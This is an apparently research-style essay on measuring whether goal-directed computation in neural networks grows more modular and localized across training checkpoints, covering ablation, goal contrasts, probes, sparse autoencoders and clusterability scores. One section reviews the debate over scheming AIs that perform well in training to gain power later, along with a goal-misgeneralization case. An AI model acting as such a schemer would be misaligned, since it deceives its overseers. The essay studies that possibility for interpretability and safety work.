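# Measuring whether goal-directed computation becomes more modular and localized during neural network training

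## What localization is supposed to show about a network's goals

Neural networks can learn to bring about an outcome, such as reaching a marked square on a grid or making a piece of software pass its tests, without anyone programming the steps. The people who train a network choose how it learns and can watch what it does, but they do not choose, and cannot easily see, which parts of its internal arithmetic steer it towards the outcome. Researchers can track those parts by saving copies of the network during training and measuring, in each copy, how many parts the goal-seeking behaviour depends on and how separable they are from everything else the network does. The computation behind the behaviour is becoming more localized if the number of parts falls from copy to copy, and more modular if the parts become more separable.

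Localization matters partly because engineers can monitor or remove a small, separate mechanism more easily than one that runs through the whole network. It also bears on a dispute in AI safety about what an AI's goal is. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature but leaves the rest of the machinery the same. Some writers picture an advanced AI's goal as something like that dial. Others think an AI might not have such a part, and that its "goal" is an observer's summary of many separate habits.

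### Networks, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a large arithmetic function built from layers of simple elements called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the multipliers in those sums. They hold what the network has learned and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the neurons produce for a particular input. Measurements of weights therefore describe the network's connections, while measurements of activations depend on which inputs the researcher chose.

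A network starts training with random weights. At each step, the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point during training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms, and treat the study of whole training trajectories as a separate research line. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it intervenes on the network's internals and shows cause and effect. The standard intervention is ablation: a researcher replaces the activity of some part of the network with zero, an average or a value from another input, then checks which parts of the behaviour are lost.

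In reinforcement learning the network gets no correct answer to copy. It acts, receives a reward, and training makes the choices that preceded high reward more likely. Developers first applied this to language models, which are networks that produce text, in a one-step form: a prompt, a response, a score, and the episode ends. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast that with agentic reinforcement learning, where the model acts over many steps, sees only part of the state of its surroundings, and can call tools or change its environment as well as write. One-step training maximizes the expected score $r(a)$ of a single response $a$. Agentic training maximizes

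$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because of that sum, a choice at step 3 can earn credit for a result at step 40. Training thus strengthens whatever keeps the actions pointed at one outcome across all those steps, and it is indifferent to whether that is one mechanism or fifty.

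Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the network carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Layers add to this list; they do not overwrite it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified formula for one layer:

$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_{\ell}(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(r_{\ell})_t + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(r_{\ell}(t)).$$

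Here $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream for token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention term comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term comes from neurons that process each position separately. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one head's or neuron's contribution and leave the rest of that layer's output in place, though every later layer then receives an altered stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore uses attention heads and single MLP neurons as its basic units of intervention.

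Single neurons are awkward units, however, because a transformer has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the concepts as "smeared" over many neurons at once as a result, which researchers call superposition. Many researchers instead work with features, which are patterns of activity that each seem to represent one variable. Unlike heads and neurons, which are parts of the architecture, features are guesses about what the network computes and can be wrong.

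### Scheming and the goal slot

A scheming AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a probability of about 25% that this would happen if developers used baseline machine-learning methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. He examines a counting argument that a very wide range of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to earn high reward without scheming, so training seems more likely, other things equal, to produce a schemer.

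Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail everywhere else than fit it and generalize. Yet networks do generalize, and in one of their examples a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. We can predict outcomes by counting functions only if each function is equally likely, an assumption philosophers call the principle of indifference, and SGD does not select functions with equal probability.

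Defenders of the counting argument can appeal to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would restrict the principle of indifference to variables that explain other variables. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, they may count goals without counting behaviours, and the comparison with generalization fails. This defence requires goals to be causally prior to behaviour, so it depends on what is inside the network. Carlsmith had described a picture in which goals are prior: a "goal slot" holds the goal, a separate "goal-achieving engine" pursues whatever the slot contains, and changing the contents redirects the same engine.

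Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behavior. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this account, training produces a collection of heuristics, each triggered by its own context, which people may or may not find convenient to summarize as a goal.

Only one of the several arguments against expecting SGD to build a goal slot and a separate engine is really about the network's structure. The argument is that an engine able to serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its actual goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network end to end for a task also tends to work better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

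They also argue that an inner goal would not matter even if it had a known location. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes $N$ operation plans, a classifier scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system has an explicit objective, located in the classifier. They argue that raising $N$ would yield plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than cunning schemes for avoiding lawsuits. The system's behavior depends on both the proposals and the classifier, so the classifier is a poor guide to the goal one would ascribe to the whole system.

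The remaining argument is about the content of goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. He noted that where most such dots are flies, natural selection would not favor one goal over the other, and he took this as a problem for Darwinism. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that there is no inner goal as precise as Fodor's question assumes. They may be right, but a vague goal could be localized in a small part of the frog's brain as easily as a precise one.

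Carlsmith answered that explicitly represented goals do help explain human behaviour. For example, a man buys a flight to New York because he wants to be there and has worked out that the flight will get him there, and reductionism risks losing this explanation. He also conceded that if models are goal-directed only in a thin sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. Another commenter pointed out that people have internal goals and do scheme, even against overseers who selected them for good behaviour, so an argument that AIs will not scheme needs a premise that is false of people. The commenter was unsure that "goal slot" describes a brain well.

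Belrose and Pope wrote that goal realism leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation" about inner motives. A commenter objected that this holds only if nobody ever builds tools good enough to detect such motives. The objection seems correct, and such tools could also test the cost argument, which is a claim about network structure.

Later discussion narrowed the original essay's position. The essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals, and its attack on realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference reasoning. The dispute over counting arguments has continued. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives such arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how training actually works. On that view, observations of how training builds goal-directed behaviour are useful whatever they show.

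### What each side might expect inside

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a network could come to act as if it had a goal. Clean goal-directedness has the slot and the engine. Messy goal-directedness arises from many local heuristics and impulses, with no firm line between goals, beliefs and abilities. He treats the difference as a spectrum, puts humans in the middle, and calls it "a very open question" how closely the clean picture will match a real network's mechanisms. He thinks messiness doesn't make a system safe, as humans show, but that it changes some of the arguments. For example, he notes in *The goal guarding hypothesis* that one argument for scheming makes most sense if the slot and the engine are quite separable.

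A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay sketched a toy design for one extreme, in which the goal is a separate component. A world model turns each proposed action into a list of predictions, a second list of numbers weights those predictions into a score, and the system takes the action with the best score. The second list is the goal, and replacing it would make the same system pursue a different end. At the other extreme, an agent might find the exit of a maze by turning left at blue tiles, hugging the wall in long corridors and heading for bright patches. It would reach the exit as reliably as the first design on familiar mazes, even though no part of it represents the exit.

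A goal realist might expect that as training covers more kinds of task, the same small set of units comes to steer behaviour in all of them, so that ablating those units disrupts goal pursuit in every task but leaves other abilities intact. A reductionist might expect the important units to differ between contexts, with further training adding more of them or refining the existing ones. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect either trend. Pressure to adapt across varied environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments favours local rules of thumb. A trend may therefore reflect the mix of training tasks as much as the amount of training.

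Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, but neither they nor Carlsmith, on the other side of the debate, says how many heads or neurons a goal-like behaviour should occupy or how that number should change between checkpoints. Experimenters therefore have to choose any threshold themselves.

Behaviour alone will not settle what goals a network has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through small grids towards a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This could reflect a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or a habit triggered by seeing one. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a coarse map of the grid, including the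 rough position of the goal, from the model's activations. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or how many parts of the network carry it.

Some philosophers doubt that examining a network's internals can settle what its goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that very different mechanisms can implement the same goal, even within one system, and that a goal depends partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that searches only for "something yellow" may still be after cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two classes, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This experiment is narrow because it involved no activations or ablation, and sorting points is very different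 from pursuing a goal. Their argument about multiple mechanisms is harder to dismiss, because it means that a part found in one network need not have a counterpart in another.

### Separate parts and few parts

"Modular" has two meanings in this literature. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. It is functionally modular if the groups do different things, which researchers can detect from the groups' activity or from what breaks when a group is removed. Inferring one kind of modularity from the other is risky, as Béna and Goodman (2025) show in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each, gave each module its own handwritten digit to read, and set a task that ideally required the modules to exchange only one bit.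 They then varied the number of connections between the modules. Q, a standard score of structural modularity, has a maximum of 0.5 in this design. The modules specialized strongly only when Q was close to that maximum, and specialization was still weak at values above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remained.

Localization concerns how few units a computation needs, while modularity concerns how separate it is from other computations. To see how they differ, suppose a network of 1,000 neurons has to carry two numbers: $a$, the direction of the goal, and $b$, an unrelated quantity such as the brightness of the room. Half the neurons have activation $a+b$ and the other half $a-b$, so if $a=3$ and $b=1$, the activations are 4 and 2. Later layers recover $a$ by averaging all the activations, and $b$ by taking half the difference between the two groups'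 activations.

Every neuron now carries both numbers. Setting any single neuron to zero barely changes either number, and setting a whole half to zero corrupts both, so a search for "the goal neurons" finds none. The two computations are still perfectly separable, because subtracting 3 from every neuron gives activations of 1 and −1, which removes $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The computation is therefore modular but not localized, at least when the units are neurons. If the common average were treated as a single unit, the same computation would be as localized as it could be.

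Goal-directed computation can also be localized without being modular. Suppose one neuron encodes the direction of the goal and, on other inputs, tracks whether a bracket is still open. Ablating it abolishes the goal-seeking, which shows that the behaviour depends on a small part of the network, but it also ruins the punctuation because that part serves both functions.

The first case occurs in trained networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociation, a test from neuroscience in which one lesion harms task A and spares task B while another does the opposite. They studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, lesions to sets of individual neurons scored 0.00 for double dissociation on a pair of unrelated tasks. The score rose to 0.37 after the researchers rotated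 the space of activations, as the averaging in the example above does, and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. Networks with a different activation function scored 0.59 with lesions to individual neurons alone. Researchers who ablated only neurons would therefore have wrongly concluded that the first type of network was not modular.

Researchers use three kinds of measure to track modularity and localization across checkpoints. Clusterability measures treat the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as links, and score how cleanly it divides into groups with strong internal and weak external connections. Attribution sparsity measures estimate, usually from gradients, how much each unit contributes to a chosen output, then calculate how concentrated the total is in a few units. Ablation concentration measures count the fewest units researchers must ablate to remove a given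 share of the behaviour.

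## Choosing the behaviour, the test inputs and the units

All three kinds of measure need a number for how strongly a network pursues its goal. The success rate is a flawed choice because it also depends on other abilities. An agent that fetches a cup has to see the cup, understand the request, find a way round the table and favour the cup over everything else in the room, and it can fail if any of these goes wrong. If researchers counted every unit whose removal lowers the success rate as a "goal unit", they would include much of the agent's visual system. A trend across checkpoints might then show only that vision had become more compact.

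The success rate also may not show which goal the agent has. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. On the training levels, the same moves get the coin and reach the end, so ablations scored on those levels could not have shown which goal a unit served.

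Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal pursuit from competence with a ratio:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's total reward, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the reward from random actions, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the agent would earn if it made full use of its abilities, as estimated from separate subtasks. In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy instrument and then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below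 1, often because they took too few measurements. An ablation that shortens the tower might damage either the model's ability to measure or its tendency to use that ability, and only the tendency has to do with the goal.

Instruction following is a third ability to separate out, because a language-model agent usually gets its goal as an instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a simple test in which a model gets the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a clearly defined alternative. A model that gives the correct answer to the usual instruction both times can do the task but ignored the alternative.

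### Goal contrasts

A goal contrast uses the same method to find goal-relevant units. The researcher keeps the scene fixed, changes only which outcome the network's goal favours, and measures how much the network's preference between two actions shifts.

Imagine a robot in a room with a cup on its left and a book on its right. It receives one of two instructions, $g$: fetch the cup, or fetch the book. For each instruction, compute

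$$D(g) = \log P(\text{left} \mid \text{room}, g) - \log P(\text{right} \mid \text{room}, g),$$

and take the difference $G = D(\text{cup}) - D(\text{book})$ as the goal-contrast score. The table gives invented probabilities for the intact network and for three ablations. "Success" is the average probability of stepping towards the requested object.

| Network | Told "cup": left / right / other | Told "book": left / right / other | Success | $G$ |
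|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.72 | 3.47 |
| Unit A ablated | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.55 | 0.08 / 0.32 / 0.60 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Unit B ablated | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Unit C ablated | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.68 | 3.47 |

Ablating A reduces success the most because the robot becomes clumsy, but it still prefers the requested object by the same odds as before. With B ablated, the robot walks to an object 90% of the time, but the instruction doesn't affect which one. Ablating C biases the robot to the left, which would look like stronger pursuit of the cup in a test that used only the cup instruction. Comparing the two instructions cancels this bias.

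B is therefore the candidate, but it might register the word "cup", hold the chosen target, encode the cup's location, or store the command "step left". Swapping activity between runs helps to distinguish these possibilities. A unit that encodes only the cup's location has the same activity under both instructions, so replacing its activity in the book run with its activity in the cup run changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero could greatly lower the score. To distinguish a target from a movement, the researcher can copy B's activity from the cup run into a book run in a mirrored room, where the cup is on the right. The robot should turn right if B holds the target and keep going left if B holds the movement. It is harder to rule out that B registers the word, but the researcher can test whether the network can still name the object in the instruction when B is ablated.

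Real scenes can meet the fixed-scene condition exactly. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of robot-control models, used 256 scenes with 515 instructions, each naming a different object in its scene, and checked pixel by pixel that the starting images were identical. Any difference in the network's activity at the start must therefore come from the instruction. The comparison gets harder later in an episode, because runs with different instructions reach different states. It is harder from the start for agents that take no instructions. For example, a researcher can usually change a maze-solving network's target only by changing the maze.

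The contrast misses computation that both runs share, which matters for the dispute over goal slots. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and the same sentence about Joe Biden with "America". Swapping activations between the two runs finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any part that works identically for both, such as one that makes the answer a country. Similarly, a cup-or-book contrast can find a goal slot, if there is one, but will miss most of a general engine that plans routes to whatever the slot contains. A small set of units found this way is evidence about how the network selects a target, but the rest of its goal-directed computation may still be large.

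### Scoring the contrast

Log-probabilities are convenient because the difference between two of them equals the difference between the corresponding logits, the raw scores from which a network computes probabilities. Using raw probabilities instead can change where a computation appears to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both probability and logit difference to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With probability, more of the effect appeared at the last token of the subject's name. The ratio reported for that position was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference in one set-up, and 1.74 and 0.77 in another.

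If an action takes several tokens to write, its score is the sum

$$S(a) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the input and $a_{<t}$ the part of the action already written. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this sum for numbers that a model reads off bar charts, since the first token of a number may not identify it. Longer phrases tend to get lower sums, but the same two phrases appear on both sides of a goal contrast, so most of that handicap cancels.

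Models that reason in writing before they act need to be measured differently. The reasoning usually determines the action before the model writes it, so the probability of that action is close to 1 however uncertain the choice was earlier. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran their grid-world agent repeatedly and counted how often it chose each move.

### A language-model agent in a grid world

Their study illustrates how much one can learn about an agent's goal without locating it. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The researchers used grids from 7×7 to 15×15 with six wall densities, and compared each move with the shortest routes to the goal. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like.

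Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's routes didn't depend on incidental features of the layout. The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door. But useless keys distracted it, as in the runs described earlier. When two routes were equally short and one held a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%).

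The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. On 11×11 grids, a two-layer probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of squares, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The estimated position of the goal was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, accuracy in identifying the squares' contents fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% by chance. Longer plans were only weakly decodable, with the best probe predicting the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

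Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map their probe decoded from the model. They infer that many errors came from an imprecise internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Their appendix makes this less convincing, because between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the true grid. A model acting on the decoded map should not do so well where that map is mistaken. The most likely explanation is that the probe is a poor copy of whatever the model uses, and they acknowledge that restricting the probe to a single square for the goal discards information.

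They also tried to change the model's move directly. They took pairs of 7×7 grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other at one of three layers. The move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It did change when they copied all layers at once, though according to the main text they did this only at the tokens that show the grid and the token just before the action. They conclude that the information is distributed across layers, which may be right. But copying every layer at the grid's tokens comes close to replacing the grid itself, so its success is weak evidence about where the information is. The model's written reasoning may also contain a second record of the chosen move. Because they examined only one finished model, their results cannot show whether the computation becomes more localized during training.

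### Information that is present and information that a network uses

The gap between the probes and the interventions should not be surprising, because the grid was in the prompt and a deterministic model's input fixes its activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that a probe needs a baseline showing how well one could reconstruct the same fact without the network's own processing. Without that baseline, we can't rule out that the probe is computing the fact itself.

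A network may work out a fact without using it in its output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that the count could be decoded from certain final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. It also found the reverse in some middle-layer activations, which changed the answer when swapped even though probes found little about the count in them.

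*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the difference between decodability and causal influence for a probe that reads whether a language model treats a statement as true. The paper ranked features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

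Some studies ablate features and then measure only the effect on a probe. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict when an agent needs a tool, set the most predictive features to zero and reran the probes. They note that this tests the probes and does not establish what controls the model's choice of action. Probes can suggest where to intervene, but counting goal units requires intervening on candidate units and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

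### Heads, neurons, features, directions and weights

Superposition makes it hard to decide what to intervene on. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another but many more that are nearly so, and a network can use the extra ones if few features are active at once. The smallest example has two neurons and three features, which the network stores as

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

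Later layers read a feature by projecting the activity onto its direction and setting negative results to zero. When only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are 0.

Suppose $f_1$ means "the target is the cup". Ablating the first neuron erases $f_1$, and ablating the second leaves it unchanged, so the goal seems to live in one neuron. Now suppose $f_2$ has that meaning instead. Ablating only the first neuron lowers the reading of $f_2$ to 0.75, while ablating only the second lowers it to 0.25 and makes $f_2$ indistinguishable from $f_3$. The goal now seems spread over two neurons, although the network stores it the same way, just rotated by 120 degrees.

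Trained language models show effects of this kind on a larger scale. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the units behind six tasks in five models. They searched first among attention heads and whole MLP blocks (between 234 and 1,188 per model), then among single MLP neurons (at least 229,000). With heads and blocks, a typical example of a task shared 88.6% of its important units with the set common to that task. But ablating another task's set did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. With neurons, the overlap between examples fell to 3.9% and the difference in damage rose to 29.4 points. Switching from heads and blocks to neurons therefore makes the same models look fairly modular instead of hardly modular.

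Measuring one step earlier or later can matter just as much. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, mixes them through a weight matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer units to account for this behaviour when they counted activations before the mixing rather than outputs after it. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a significance that the mixed outputs lack. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

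Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. The researcher chooses the length of the list, which affects the count. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations and use one. In a real SAE, they found that a feature for Einstein broke down into others for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". SAE features also did little to resolve the conflict that Li and Subramani found. In the one model where they tried SAEs, the features behaved much like neurons.

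Researchers can also ablate a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, such as the common average in the earlier 1,000-neuron example. But counting directions is a poor way to measure concentration, because the average difference between activity under "cup" and activity under "book" is a single direction in any layer, however many neurons contribute to it. Finding one direction that controls the behaviour is therefore weak evidence of concentration unless the same direction also controls it for new scenes and new goals.

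The last option is to divide up the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a language model into simple pieces and trained the pieces so that few were necessary for any given input, even when an adversary chose which of the others to ablate. In attention layers the pieces typically spanned several heads, so counting heads would have recorded one mechanism as several. The approach is promising for comparing checkpoints because training changes the weights, but the model had only 67 million parameters and four layers.

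These counts all assume that units contribute roughly independently. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that the internal representations of an instruction interact, so their joint effects differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Weight Patching* found a similar overall organization across six instruction-following tasks, but neurons selected for one task usually restored that task best, which complicates the search for a single set of goal units.

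### Why the choices should come first

With five kinds of unit, three thresholds and two scores, a researcher has 30 ways to measure the same trend, and some will probably show a behaviour becoming more concentrated while others show it spreading out. Suppose that between an early checkpoint and a later one, the number of units that account for half of a behaviour rises from 10 to 20, while the number that account for 80% of it falls from 100 to 60. The behaviour has spread out if the threshold is half and become more concentrated if it is 80%, so a researcher who has seen the results can choose which conclusion to report.

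Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can seem reasonable. Li and Subramani tried ten thresholds for the share of examples a unit must appear in to count as part of a task's set. They featured the 50% threshold because it was the only one at which neurons showed any overlap for most models and tasks. They also published the full range, which is enough for describing finished models. But in a study of trends during training, choosing the threshold this way could produce the trend.

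Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test them. Checkpoint studies can separate the two by exploring on one training run and confirming on another with different initial random weights. The researchers would write down the input pairs, score, units and thresholds before opening the second run's checkpoints. I expect the best choice of units to include at least one coarse and one fine, such as heads and neurons, because results for the two can differ sharply. If only the results for heads then show a trend towards concentration, the researchers should limit their claim to heads.

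## Measuring how well a network divides into clusters

Unlike the other two kinds of measure, clusterability needs no test inputs and no score for the behaviour. Researchers calculate it from the weights alone, so repeating the measurement at every checkpoint takes little compute. But it describes the whole network, so a change in clusterability during training may be unrelated to the network's goal.

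Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard procedure in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* and applied it to image classifiers. They represented each network as a graph, divided the graph into groups with an algorithm, scored the division, and compared the score with those of copies of the network with shuffled weights.

### Scoring a division

The simplest case is a pure MLP, in which each layer feeds only the next. Each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, becomes a point in the graph. A link joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) instead slide small filters over an image, and each filter produces one map, or channel. For these networks, Filan and colleagues used channels as points and summed the absolute values of the weights between two channels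 to get the strength of their link.

Their score is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For a division into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of link strengths over every neuron in the group, so a link between two members counts twice. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group, so a lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

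The other common score is $Q$, which compares the strength inside the groups with what one would expect by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \frac{W_{\text{in}}(X_i)}{m} - \left( \frac{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}{2m} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $m$ is the total strength of all links and $W_{\text{in}}(X_i)$ is the strength of the links inside group $i$. The squared term is the share of link strength that would fall inside the group if every neuron kept its total link strength but connected at random.

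Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. The links A–C and B–D have strength 0.9, and the cross links A–D and B–C have strength 0.1. Each neuron's links add up to 1, so if we group A with C and B with D, each group has a volume of 2. The links between the groups add up to 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. The links within the groups have 1.8 of the total strength of 2.0, or 90%, compared with 50% expected by chance, so $Q$ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If all four links had strength 0.5 instead, the n-cut would be 1.0 and $Q$ would be 0.

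Even the first of these networks might not have specialized parts, as Béna and Goodman's two-module networks showed.

Checking every possible division is feasible for four neurons but not for a thousand. Filan and colleagues therefore used spectral clustering, which finds a good division without guaranteeing the best one. Let $A$ be the table of link strengths and $D$ a table with each neuron's total link strength on its diagonal. The algorithm calculates

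$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$$

and takes the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, so together they give every neuron a position in a $k$-dimensional space, where strongly linked neurons tend to lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neighbouring points. In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The second gives 1 to A and C and −1 to B and D, which recovers the two groups.

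The researcher has to choose $k$, and n-cuts for different values of $k$ are not comparable. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for their main results and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10. But with 2 groups, none of the 40 networks they checked was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Maximizing $Q$ also determines the number of groups, but that number can change from one checkpoint to the next.

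### Comparing with shuffled weights

A network can have a low n-cut even if training hasn't organized it. If a layer has a few large weights and many tiny ones, some division will probably avoid cutting most of the large ones, even if their positions are random. To check for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer, then clustered each copy afresh and calculated its n-cut. They called a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut was lower than those of its shuffled copies, and used "absolute clusterability" for the n-cut on its own.

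This null model matters most after pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Sparse graphs tend to be easier to divide, so pruning can lower the n-cut even if the remaining weights are in random positions. A stricter null model keeps the zeros in place and shuffles only the remaining weights. The pruned MLPs that Filan and colleagues tested this way still had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. But those copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so some of the structure came from the pattern of weights that pruning removed.

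In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found the same in the MLP blocks of a vision transformer that classifies images. The gap between the n-cuts of the shuffled and real weights rose from 0.27 to 0.54 after one method pruned 70% of the weights. With the stricter shuffle, the gap in the pruned network was only 0.33. Pruning also did not shrink the sets of units that the network needed to recognize each class.

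Shuffling can also make a network look less modular than it is, because it spreads the large weights evenly over the neurons. Filan and colleagues trained some MLPs with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights towards zero. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 10.06 on handwritten digits, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. The shuffled copies probably scored lower because shuffling scattered the few surviving weights into small, almost disconnected fragments, which are easy to separate. The comparison is then weak evidence about whether the original network had modules.

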